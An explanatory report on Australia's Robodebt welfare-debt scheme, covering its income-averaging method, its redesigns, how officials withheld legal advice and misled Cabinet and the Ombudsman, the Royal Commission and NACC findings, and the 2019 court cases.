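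Flags could also expire automatically, even if the person's circumstances had not changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia abolish automatic expiry and remove a flag only after contacting the person and confirming that the problem had ended. It also recommended that the agency record anything likely to affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance review, whichever payment they received, and write any exclusions into the system's technical specifications. Without those changes, a person could miss out on a protection set out in policy because a database entry was missing or out of date.

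### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

After the full rollout in September 2016, DHS sent about 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. A notification only started a case and might not lead to a debt, so the two figures measure different things, but the increase was still very large. DHS expected to begin about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old yearly number.

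It did not get that far. According to Manthorpe's figures, DHS started 225,588 cases between July 2016 and April 2017. That averages about 22,600 a month, which was still more than its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

According to the Royal Commission, the Department of Human Services (DHS) rapidly expanded the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) before properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version. It also underestimated how many people would need help. DHS had planned for most people to resolve their cases online, but many telephoned or visited an office, where too few staff were trained to deal with them.

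### The 2017 and 2018 redesigns

DHS paused the OCI in January 2017 while it made improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Employment Income Confirmation replaced it in February, and Check and Update Past Income followed in October 2018 for new cases. The table compares the main steps, including changes DHS made during each phase.

| Step | Before July 2015 | OCI, 2016–17 | 2017 redesign | 2018 redesign |
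|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an officer before a debt | Normal, if the file did not settle the matter | Mainly for people who sought help or whose answers the system flagged | Officers tried to call people who had not responded | Unchanged |
| Pay records from the employer | Requested if the recipient's evidence was inadequate | Not requested | Requested in exceptional cases | Unchanged |
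| Averaging | Last resort | Default | Default | Default, with a clearer warning online |
| Recovery fee | An officer's decision, at least on paper | Automatic unless the person gave a personal reason | Only if the person never responded | Unchanged |

The 2017 redesign restored some contact between officers and recipients. DHS sent its first letter and first reminder by registered post, searched other records for newer addresses and gave people 28 days from receipt to respond. Before raising a debt against someone who had not replied, DHS needed evidence that the letter had arrived, and an officer had to try to phone the person at least twice. DHS hired about 1,500 more compliance staff over roughly the next year, and by late 2018 callers to the helpline waited about 50 seconds.

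A case now also moved from the automated process to an officer if the person disputed any part of the assessment, had certain more complicated kinds of income, or could not find payslips or bank statements. Staff had to check the department's own records when someone said they had left a job, which would have resolved the dates in Ms H's case. DHS agreed to pause recovery while it reviewed a debt internally, unless the person chose to keep paying.

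Officers used the telephone calls to explain the process, encourage people to find records and describe their review rights, but the calls did not restore the old investigation. If nobody answered, DHS could still average the tax figure. In one of Manthorpe's cases, an officer rang "Mr B" in April 2018, urged him to get bank statements and offered him more time. He chose to accept the tax data, DHS raised a debt, and he produced the statements only after the notice arrived. The call gave him a fairer chance to respond, but DHS still made the original decision without knowing what he had earned each fortnight.

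DHS rarely used its powers to obtain records from employers and banks. From May 2017, staff guidelines allowed officers to request records directly if the person had genuinely tried to get them, could not afford the cost or could not reasonably be expected to try. Manthorpe found that DHS used the powers about 570 times between April 2017 and late 2018. It began 673,524 cases between May 2017 and August 2018 alone, so it requested records in fewer than one case in 1,000. Some people will have had their own payslips, and others will have had no debt. Even so, such a low figure means that DHS had not generally returned to its old practice of asking employers for records.

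Manthorpe was satisfied that the changes had made the process fairer. The share of debts given a recovery fee fell to 37 per cent, and the share that DHS later reduced or cancelled fell from 16 per cent to 8 per cent. The fall in reductions and cancellations is weak evidence that the debts had become more accurate. DHS usually corrected a debt only after the person provided new information, and from February 2018 it was working through a large group of people who had not responded or had not finished the process. Their debts were less likely to be corrected, even if they were wrong. Many of these debts were also recent, so there had been less time to reassess them.

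The 2018 redesign mainly improved the software and its wording. People who said they had no payslips or bank statements now saw an explanation of averaging, a warning that they might repay more than they needed to, and a prompt to confirm their answer. A new filter ended the review if correcting an employer's name or dates removed the discrepancy. Separately, from July 2018, DHS used an automated tool to predict which cases would produce no debt or one too small to pursue. By December it had closed about 67,000 cases without contacting the people involved, which spared them an unnecessary demand for old records.

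By November 2018, DHS's first letters still did not explain averaging adequately, and it had sent more than a million under the previous design. It was testing a flyer with an example, suggested by the Ombudsman's office, about a woman named Susan who earned $3,300 over three fortnights on Newstart. Averaging gave her a debt of $1,015, compared with $995 using her actual earnings. A reader could reasonably conclude that saving $20 was not worth the trouble of finding old payslips, but Ms D's payslips had reduced her debt by $1,871.03. Susan also earned all the money while on benefit, so the example left out people who had worked and claimed at different times of the year, for whom averaging could produce a debt when they owed nothing.

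Recipients still had to disprove the tax figure. In a complaint from the second half of 2018, the carer of a disabled man who had never worked explained that the income probably belonged to a relative at the same address. A compliance officer said the man should get documents from the relative's employer to prove the wages were not his. DHS later accepted that its staff should have referred the case for investigation. Amato's case also fell under the redesigned process, and DHS obtained her pay records only after she sued.

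## How the scheme was approved and why the checks on it failed

In 2014, before DHS had sent any Robodebt letters, lawyers at DSS, the department responsible for social security law, advised against income averaging. Their advice never reached the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme. DHS kept raising debts over the next four years, even though frontline staff, tribunal members, the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator, senators and outside lawyers all saw some part of the problem.

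### The legal advice of 2014

Staff in DHS's Customer Compliance Branch, under growing pressure to carry out more reviews, came up with the idea of working out people's entitlements by averaging PAYG data, and the branch proposed it in an internal minute in June 2014. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the branch believed that section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act already allowed this. The Royal Commission called that a complete misunderstanding, because the section permits a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. The two officials behind the idea were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the method was unlawful.

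DSS officers heard about the proposal in October 2014, at informal meetings with no agenda or minutes. They disliked it and asked their own lawyers for an opinion. The lawyers answered that a debt produced by "annual smoothing" (averaging) might not be consistent with the legislation. LSJ dates the advice to November 2014 and adds that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed it to DHS at the time. To protect legal privilege, DSS usually shared legal advice only when asked. The Royal Commission doubted that reasoning, since the privilege belongs to the Commonwealth as a whole and departments can share advice without waiving privilege.

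DHS also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts were different. Some of the differences may have been small, so the figure does not measure how much averaging overcharged people. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with DHS's 2017 statement to Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be wrong.

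### From the minister's minute to the Cabinet committee

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and met Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS and its most senior official, a week later. In January he told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" (quoted in the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted by barnoldlaw, 2023). Campbell asked her deputy, Malisa Golightly, to prepare a brief for Morrison, known as the Executive Minute. The PAYG proposal became one of its four items.

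The two departments spent January arguing over the wording. On 16 January a DSS official named Whitecross strongly advised against the proposal in an email to Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, who later agreed in evidence that the legal advice he described was unequivocal. DSS sent DHS a list of objections on 20 January. Mark Withnell, DHS's general manager for business integrity, forwarded it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". By 23 January he had produced a new draft that mentioned neither averaging nor any need for legislation. In the Royal Commission's view, DHS had dealt with a legal objection to averaging by removing the references to averaging. Catherine Halbert, filling in for Wilson, sent back the DSS advice but softened the language of the introduction.

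Morrison was told in a February minute that the proposal needed legislative change, but the minute did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. DHS planned to review every discrepancy it had counted and projected savings of about $1 billion, according to Royal Commission findings reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, authorising DHS to develop the idea further in consultation with DSS.

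To fund the scheme, the government needed a New Policy Proposal, the document in which a minister asks Cabinet to approve a measure. A DHS official removed the reference to averaging from the draft, and said in evidence that either Withnell or another manager had told him to. The final text stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". An accompanying checklist included the question "Is legislation required?", and people who saw the answer took it to mean that lawyers had cleared the plan.

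Morrison took 51 proposals from his portfolio, including this one, to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on budget measures. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, 33 days after he had signed the minute. Officials told the Royal Commission that such haste was not unusual, but the Commission considered the time too short for a measure of this size and complexity. Finn Pratt, then secretary of DSS, testified that choosing savings involved a political judgement about which ones the Senate would pass. A change to the Act would have needed the Senate's approval, but the proposal did not include one, so DHS could start on 1 July.

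DSS received the draft proposal on 4 March and could have repeated its objection. Wilson said she did not know that DHS still intended to average. The Royal Commission believed this, but concluded that she had avoided asking how DHS could run the measure without averaging, because DHS resisted DSS's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead.

### Warnings from staff and advocates

DHS did not consult its frontline staff about the design. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, could see from her own cases that the new process did not collect enough information to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the compliance help desk, and then more senior managers. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The same day, Campbell emailed staff, assuring them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal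 Commission found that this statement was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns that Taylor and another whistleblower had raised.

Bad news also failed to reach the top of the department. Most people had not responded in the 2015 pilot, and officials drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, the department's secretary. A November email recorded Withnell's advice that the brief was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission could not tell whether Campbell had preferred to hear the results in person or her staff had been afraid to give them to her, but thought neither reflected well on her management.

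Welfare organisations wrote directly to ministers. Cassandra Goldie, who led the Australian Council of Social Service, told Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services in 2016 and 2017, about several problems. Tudge acted on some complaints about how the system worked, but did nothing about averaging or the requirement that recipients disprove the result, the two features that made the debts unreliable. The Attorney-General's Department records the Royal Commission's view that in early 2017 the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically.

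### Tribunal decisions that DHS neither appealed nor followed

Recipients could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed Centrelink decisions on their merits until 2024, to reconsider a debt. In 2016 and 2017 the tribunal set aside some debts based on averaging. The most important decision came on 8 March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged PAYG data was not sufficient evidence of an overpayment and could not create a debt in law. He ordered DHS to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

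A DHS lawyer reviewed Carney's decision, found no error of law and saw no grounds for appeal. DHS's head of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. Yet the department continued to average other people's income. It had no system for identifying tribunal decisions that affected a whole program. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a recipient with the same argument had no way to find Carney's reasons.

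DHS also did not tell other tribunal members about these decisions or its choice not to appeal them. The Royal Commission judged this a breach of the government's duty to act as a "model litigant", which requires it to help the tribunal reach the right decision even if doing so weakens its own case. DSS began one appeal, against a decision of 4 May 2018, but discontinued it after a government lawyer pointed out that an appeal would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the OCI.

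DHS considered itself free to continue because tribunal members did not all agree. Members did disagree, and one member's decision does not bind the next. But a department that believed in its position could have appealed and obtained a ruling that settled the matter for everyone. The Commonwealth also suggested that DHS had wanted to spare recipients the burden of an appeal, but the Royal Commission thought one was "entitled to be cynical" about that explanation.

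The argument became public anyway in July 2017, when the barrister Peter Hanks explained at a conference why the scheme was unlawful. A DHS lawyer in the audience emailed a running summary to Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, who sent an account to Campbell that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought outside advice. When Carney published an article on the scheme's legality in April 2018, officials in DSS began to worry as well.

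### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Royal Commission considered Glenn's investigation one of the best chances to end the scheme. When it began in January 2017, his office told DSS that the investigation would cover compliance with legislation. By then, DHS had run the scheme for 18 months without getting any legal advice on averaging. Its acting secretary, Barry Jackson, asked for advice on 6 January while Campbell was away. The Royal Commission found that Campbell later told staff to stop work on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

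DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice, although they knew about it. Two days later DSS asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers who had written it, for a further opinion. This time she advised that DHS could lawfully average income as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it, and that a DSS colleague had put pressure on her.

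On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS about the legal basis for averaging. A junior official drafted a reply with the 2014 and 2017 legal advice attached, but DSS sent only the 2017 advice. The Royal Commission found that Wilson had made that decision. DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the minute Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change, and on 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS about it. DSS replied on 1 March with both pieces of advice combined in one document. It falsely claimed that DHS had listened to its concerns in 2015 and adjusted the process. It also left out the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the same method.

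Glenn's office therefore had the 2014 advice more than a month before it published its report in April. It had drafted a passage on legality but left it out. The published report included, as an appendix, a letter from Pratt stating that the scheme complied with the legislation, which he had done nothing to verify. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission as finding that the investigation "did more harm than good", because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism.

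That protection was still in effect in 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had "determined" that the OCI complied with the law. The assurance that the scheme was lawful came from Pratt, and Glenn gave it substantial weight without examining the question himself.

Officials deceived Glenn, but that does not fully explain the outcome. The Royal Commission criticised his office for not obtaining its own legal advice and not referring the question elsewhere. The office could also have used its legal powers to demand answers when documents were plainly missing. DHS officers came to see the report's content as negotiable, and nobody in the Ombudsman's office seems to have corrected them.

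Much the same thing happened two years later. In February 2019 Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, sent DHS a draft of his follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as DHS secretary, asked him to remove the section because a recipient had taken the government to court, and told him the legal position was "not uncertain". Manthorpe agreed on 13 March. Two weeks later DHS received draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's law office, that the recipient had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, and the section did not appear in the final report.

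### Privacy, legal coordination and the Senate

In 2015 the government gave the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, $4.7 million over four years to oversee DHS's data matching, mainly a program related to Robodebt that matched types of income other than wages. The office carried out six privacy assessments, three of which touched on Robodebt. Because it chose assessments over formal investigations, it could not force DHS to hand over documents. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission judged that this approach was "too muted" and that the three assessments had little real effect.

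A fuller investigation could have examined how DHS obtained and kept the tax data. Under a 2004 protocol, DHS was supposed to destroy matched tax data it did not use, but it kept the data and built its backlog of discrepancies from it. The voluntary guidelines gave agencies 90 days after a match to decide whether to act. DHS noticed that its protocol was out of date only when journalists asked to see it. The Royal Commission also saw a serious question about whether the ATO had disclosed the data lawfully, because tax officers may not have known enough about how DHS was using it.

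Agencies must report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which asked DHS about the scheme in January 2017. Musolino told the office there was no significant legal issue. Nobody wrote the conversation down, although the official who took part accepted that an email confirming it would have taken two minutes. The office had no power to make agencies report, and it did not ask DSS, which had the 2014 advice on file.

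A Senate committee began examining the scheme in early 2017, at about the time of a report by the national auditor. The Royal Commission said little about either because parliamentary privilege restricts how other inquiries can use such evidence. A later inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs produced five interim reports and a final one, *Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission and dealt with the deliberate withholding of information. Government senators dissented. A Senate committee can question officials in public and make recommendations, but it cannot order a department to stop a scheme. The later inquiry was still holding hearings in August 2021, more than a year after the scheme closed.

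### Outside advice that stayed in draft

Two outside firms also examined the scheme. One was PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which Campbell hired in early 2017 to help fix the scheme's operational problems. By June, PwC had almost finished a report criticising the scheme. DHS paid the rest of the fee but never took delivery of the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped it because it would damage the department's reputation and her own. When the NACC later demanded records of any instruction to stop the report, PwC produced eight documents, but none contained such an instruction.

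In 2018 DSS sought outside legal advice on averaging. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director there, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017, but her request for external advice had been refused. After Carney's article, a branch manager, Allyson Essex, agreed to get it. The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft advice on 14 August 2018. Lumley compiled a folder of all the legal advice on the scheme and asked more than once what was happening. Essex agreed that officials should brief the minister, but the briefing never took place. DSS paid the firm's invoice and left the advice in draft.

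Campbell had by then moved to DSS as its secretary, and the Royal Commission thought Essex must have realised that the advice would be highly problematic for her. DSS's usual practice made it easier to do nothing, because its lawyers let whoever had requested legal advice decide whether to finalise it. An unwelcome opinion could therefore remain a draft indefinitely without anyone formally rejecting it. DHS did not stop raising averaged debts until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, had advised that they were unlawful.

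### How ministers and officials defended the scheme

The department's main answer to critics was that nothing had changed, because DHS had averaged income for decades and still did so only as a last resort. This was partly true, but under Robodebt "last resort" could mean only that nobody had answered a letter. The Royal Commission added that using averaging as a last resort did not affect its legality, because a yearly average was not adequate proof of fortnightly income even when better evidence was missing.

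Officials also argued that people had a fair chance to correct the figures. Leon asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and by Leon's account Musolino replied that a decision-maker was entitled to rely on the best evidence available at the time. The Royal Commission rejected this as a legal principle. The best available evidence may still be too weak to support a decision. DHS's own lawyers had tried to make a case for averaging in January 2017, but the Royal Commission described their arguments as weak and unconvincing.

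Ministers defended the scheme as a way of recovering taxpayers' money. Tudge publicly linked it to a crackdown on fraud, though he knew fraud was a very small part of the problem. When recipients criticised the scheme in the media, his office used information about them to respond, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. He believed he was bound by Cabinet's decision to run the scheme. Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services from late 2015, assumed the approval process had settled whether the scheme was legal, though he had not seen what the proposal said. Michael Keenan, who took over Tudge's portfolio in December 2017, read in his briefing papers that the scheme's legal basis was "sound".

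Stuart Robert, the last minister to run the scheme, told the Royal Commission that Cabinet solidarity had obliged him to support it in public. The Commission accepted that ministers must back Cabinet's decisions, but found that Robert had gone further by quoting debt accuracy figures that he knew could not be right. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* records Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the findings came out, reading that passage aloud at a press conference. Robert replied that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down, as quoted in RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. Tudge said his lawyers saw no basis for a successful case against him.

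Ministers said in their defence that their departments had often misinformed them, and this was true. But by early 2017 several of them knew DHS was averaging income, and seeing the flaw in that took no technical knowledge. The Royal Commission remarked of Porter that it did not take a genius to see that a yearly average would be inaccurate for people whose income varied. He could have asked his department for its legal advice, which would have included the 2014 opinion.

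### What the two inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that began work in July 2023. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought the Royal Commission had already aired the issues fully. After hundreds of people complained, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle then reconsidered the decision. The investigation, called Operation Myrtleford, started in April 2025 under deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who heard 39 witnesses in private and published her report in March 2026.

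| Person and role | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
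| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Knew that the proposal misled Cabinet; blocked legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

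The Royal Commission had to explain how the scheme came about and who had failed in their duties. It could refer a person if its information might raise a corruption issue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) instead had to decide whether particular conduct was corrupt as defined in its own Act, which covers breaches of public trust and conduct that harms the honest or impartial performance of official duties. Someone can do a job badly, or fail to ask a question they should have asked, without meeting that definition.

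Kilgour made her findings on the balance of probabilities, meaning she had to be satisfied that a fact was more likely true than not. For serious allegations, Australian law requires strong evidence even at this standard, a rule from the 1938 case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use everything the NACC had heard. Witnesses must answer the NACC's questions even if the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against them.

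This is why Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Withnell told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. Without that evidence, Kilgour wrote in the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), there would be reasonable doubt about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind. She concluded that the admissible evidence against Wilson was also insufficient.

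The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. Both accepted that the budget proposal was misleading and that officials had written it. The Royal Commission reasoned that Morrison should have asked why the proposal he took to Cabinet in March indicated that the plan needed no new legislation, when a minute he had signed in February stated that it did. Kilgour thought Morrison was entitled to assume that his department had resolved the problem, since ministers rely on officials for legal advice and DSS had not told him that the need for legislation remained.

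Morrison welcomed the result the day the report appeared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), published on his website, he expressed sympathy for the people affected and blamed the failures during his time as minister on officials who had not given accurate advice. He said that history would have been very different if DSS had not withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation. He also argued that the NACC had vindicated his evidence about averaging, which the Royal Commission had rejected as untrue.

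The passages Morrison quotes support that last point only in part. They confirm that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, which the Royal Commission had largely accepted. But the Commission had not believed his claim that officials told him in 2015 that averaging of the kind proposed was an established and "foundational" way of working. Morrison also said that implementation began after he had left the portfolio. That is true of the online system, but DHS ran its pilots in the first half of 2015 and began the manual program that July. According to ThePrint, he monitored the rollout that year as social services minister.

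The article in Monash Lens objects that findings like Kilgour's let ministers escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them. The objection has force in this case because officials shaped their advice to suit what they believed the minister wanted, and the minister then relied on it. But the objection concerns what ministers ought to answer for, and Kilgour had to apply a statutory test of honesty and good faith.

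### Public service sanctions

A separate inquiry examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. The Royal Commission had referred only current staff, because the service cannot punish people who have left, but the government added former agency heads. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, published the results in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). Of the 16 people investigated, 12 had breached the code, a total of 97 times. NewsX's *Robodebt sanctions limited penalties for staff and what the inquiry reveals* reports that Campbell and Leon accounted for 25 of those breaches.

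The breaches included lack of care, lack of integrity and misleading others. A person could therefore break the code without acting corruptly, so Campbell could be in breach in 2024 and cleared by the NACC in 2026. The investigators thought no single person was wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures, according to SBS. Only four people still worked in the public service and received penalties, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

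By March 2026 every investigation that arose from the Royal Commission had ended without a criminal charge, and the government released the sealed chapter. Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she described the lack of consequences as "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The Royal Commission had recommended a power, modelled on a Queensland law, to make formal disciplinary declarations against former officials. A declaration would state the penalty the person would have received, which could matter if they wanted to return to government work.

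### Changes to budget rules and the Ombudsman's powers

The government has since tightened the rules for budget proposals. A department must now tell Cabinet whether a measure needs new legislation to be lawful, separately from whether the spending does. The old checklist had blurred the two questions. Departments must also identify who gave any legal advice and whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with it. By November 2024 the government had implemented five of the six recommendations on the budget process, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024). It was still working on the remaining one, which requires the two welfare departments to record the assumptions behind their savings estimates.

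The government did not fully adopt one of the five recommendations. The Royal Commission wanted departments to attach the legal advice itself, but the government decided that short summaries would be more useful to ministers. A department that wants its measure approved can soften a summary, as DHS and DSS did with the minute in 2015. The new rules make this riskier because an official can no longer leave the subject out and would have to make a false statement about what the government's lawyers had agreed to.

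The Royal Commission proposed that the two departments either finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. This rule would have forced a decision on the Clayton Utz opinion. The Commission also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on welfare, so that other recipients could read a ruling like Carney's.

The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also recommended stronger powers for his staff when they enter an agency's premises, and a log of their communications with the agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, so it made none of its own.

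These measures should make it harder for a department to conceal advice, but they would not by themselves have changed what happened in April 2017, when the Ombudsman's office already had the 2014 advice and published its report without addressing it. The Royal Commission wrote that an Ombudsman must be prepared to take a stand against an agency. However, after hearing from the current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, it made no formal recommendation on when the office should use its power to compel answers.

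## The 2019 court cases and why the debts were unlawful

Two people challenged Robodebt debts in the Federal Court in 2019, both represented by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Madeleine Masterton's debt was cancelled before a judge could rule on it. Deanna Amato's case led to court orders on 27 November 2019. The government conceded shortly before the hearing, so the orders were made by agreement and the two sides never argued the case in front of a judge, although the orders are often described as the ruling against Robodebt.

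### What the government had to establish

Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act, a welfare payment is a debt to the government "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. Section 1223 makes a payment a debt when the person who received it was not entitled to it. Because the income test applies fortnight by fortnight, DHS had to show in which fortnights it had overpaid a person, and by how much.

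An official also had to decide that this had happened. The Act did not expressly require such a decision, and no court had considered these two sections in detail. In its submissions for Amato, Victoria Legal Aid relied on *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 case about an older version of the law. The Director-General had argued that a debt arose automatically, which would have left a tribunal with no decision to review. The court unanimously disagreed. Justice Toohey found it hard to see how the government could recover an overpayment unless an official had first made a decision about it. Amato's lawyers argued that the official must have a rational basis for that decision, meaning material capable of showing an overpayment.

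A yearly average is not such material. Carney, the tribunal member who had rejected an averaged debt in 2017, compared this average to Australia's average yearly rainfall, which does not show when there was a drought or a flood (Carney, 2018).

Even when an income total proves that a person failed to declare earnings, it may not prove a debt. Suppose someone receives the invented $500 payment from the earlier examples all year and declares no earnings, but an employer reports wages of $2,600. The tax record is the same however the wages were spread over the year, but the debt depends on when they were earned. If the person earned $100 in each of the 26 fortnights, all of it fell within the free area and they owe nothing. If they earned the money equally across two fortnights, they owe $1,000, and if they earned it equally across three, they owe $1,150.

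A recipient's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of what they earned in a given fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid argued that by raising debts when people didn't reply, DHS had reversed the burden of proof without authority from Parliament. It also argued that the Act let officials spread certain kinds of income over longer periods only for specified purposes, and that it gave DHS ample powers to obtain pay records. Both points suggested that Parliament had not meant officials to fill gaps by averaging.

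DHS usually argued that it could rely on the best evidence available. In Amato's case, it had better evidence on file than averaged tax data, because she had declared her earnings each fortnight. DHS instructed officers not to use such declarations unless they could verify them, but allowed them to use averaged tax data. DHS was entitled to question a declaration that conflicted with other evidence. But Amato's tax total did not conflict with her declarations, because it covered a full year's work and she had been on Austudy for only about the last three months of that year.

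### The Masterton case

Masterton received her Robodebt letter in mid-2018, according to a speech to Parliament reproduced in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, on a Labor MP's website. Leon, the DHS secretary, had cited Masterton's case when asking the Ombudsman to leave legality out of his 2019 report. On 27 March 2019, government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning because averaged tax data would not establish that she owed a debt.

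DHS then recalculated the debt and reduced it to zero. According to the speech, the government had recalculated debts in this way on 76 other occasions. Masterton no longer had to pay, but the court no longer had a live debt to rule on, and DHS could continue averaging other people's income.

The department treated the advice as though it concerned only Masterton. Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, asked Storen, a former DHS official, whether he had really thought that Masterton's debt had no legal basis but everyone else's was fine. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that he eventually accepted that the advice clearly implied the wider scheme was unlawful. He said he had understood at the time that the government still needed to consider its broader position. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns*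 (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that some of Leon's actions in the litigation were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme".

### Amato's debt and her tax refund

Miles Browne and Charley Brumby-Rendell, who describe the litigation in Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), were Amato's lawyers. Amato did not know she had a debt until DHS had collected more than half of it.

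Amato stopped receiving Centrelink payments in July 2014 and moved house that October. She had no duty to give Centrelink her new address. According to the facts agreed with the Commonwealth (the federal government), DHS sent a registered letter to her old address in September 2017, and Australia Post reported that it had arrived. A second registered letter was returned in October. DHS kept writing to the old address, sending eight letters there in all.

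On the morning of 27 February 2018, a compliance officer made a provisional calculation from the tax data, telephoned Amato and left a message. The next morning an officer left another message and noted, "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". Fifty-three minutes after that call, an officer raised the debt of $2,924.28. DHS added a recovery fee of $291.10, termed a penalty in the Act, and wrote to the old address to demand $3,215.38.

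In September 2018 DHS took Amato's entire tax refund of $1,709.87 by garnishee, a legal power to collect a debt from money that someone else owes the debtor. Ten days later, she updated her address online. The earlier letters were not visible in her account, and DHS did not resend them. Her accountant told her in January 2019 what had happened to the refund.

After she phoned, DHS corrected one mistake and lowered the total to $2,754.82, including a penalty of $250.40. In April it asked her for a further $1,116.71, of which about $72 was interest. She agreed to a payment plan and paid $60 under it.

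Amato sued on 6 June 2019. On 9 July, without telling her, DHS used its legal powers to require records from her bank and the café where she had worked. The café replied in one week and the bank in two. These records reduced the alleged overpayment to $1.48, which DHS waived. On 28 August it repaid the $1,769.87 it had collected.

Like Masterton, Amato now had nothing left to pay. But DHS had kept her refund for almost a year, and her claim for interest on it gave her a reason to continue the case. Her lawyers argued that the court had to decide whether the debt, the penalty and the seizure had been lawful before it could decide whether she was due interest. The government later settled the interest claim for $92.

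### The Solicitor-General's advice and the November announcement

DHS asked the Solicitor-General, Stephen Donaghue, for advice in August 2019. His opinion, catalogued in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Exhibit 4-5458* (2023), dealt with the use of averaged PAYG data under the Act in general, so officials could not treat it as advice about one person's debt. In September he advised that the government had no proper legal basis to raise, demand or recover debts based solely on averaging, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The Royal Commission thought DHS should have been prompted to ask him earlier, and would have been if DSS had passed on the Clayton Utz draft in August 2018.

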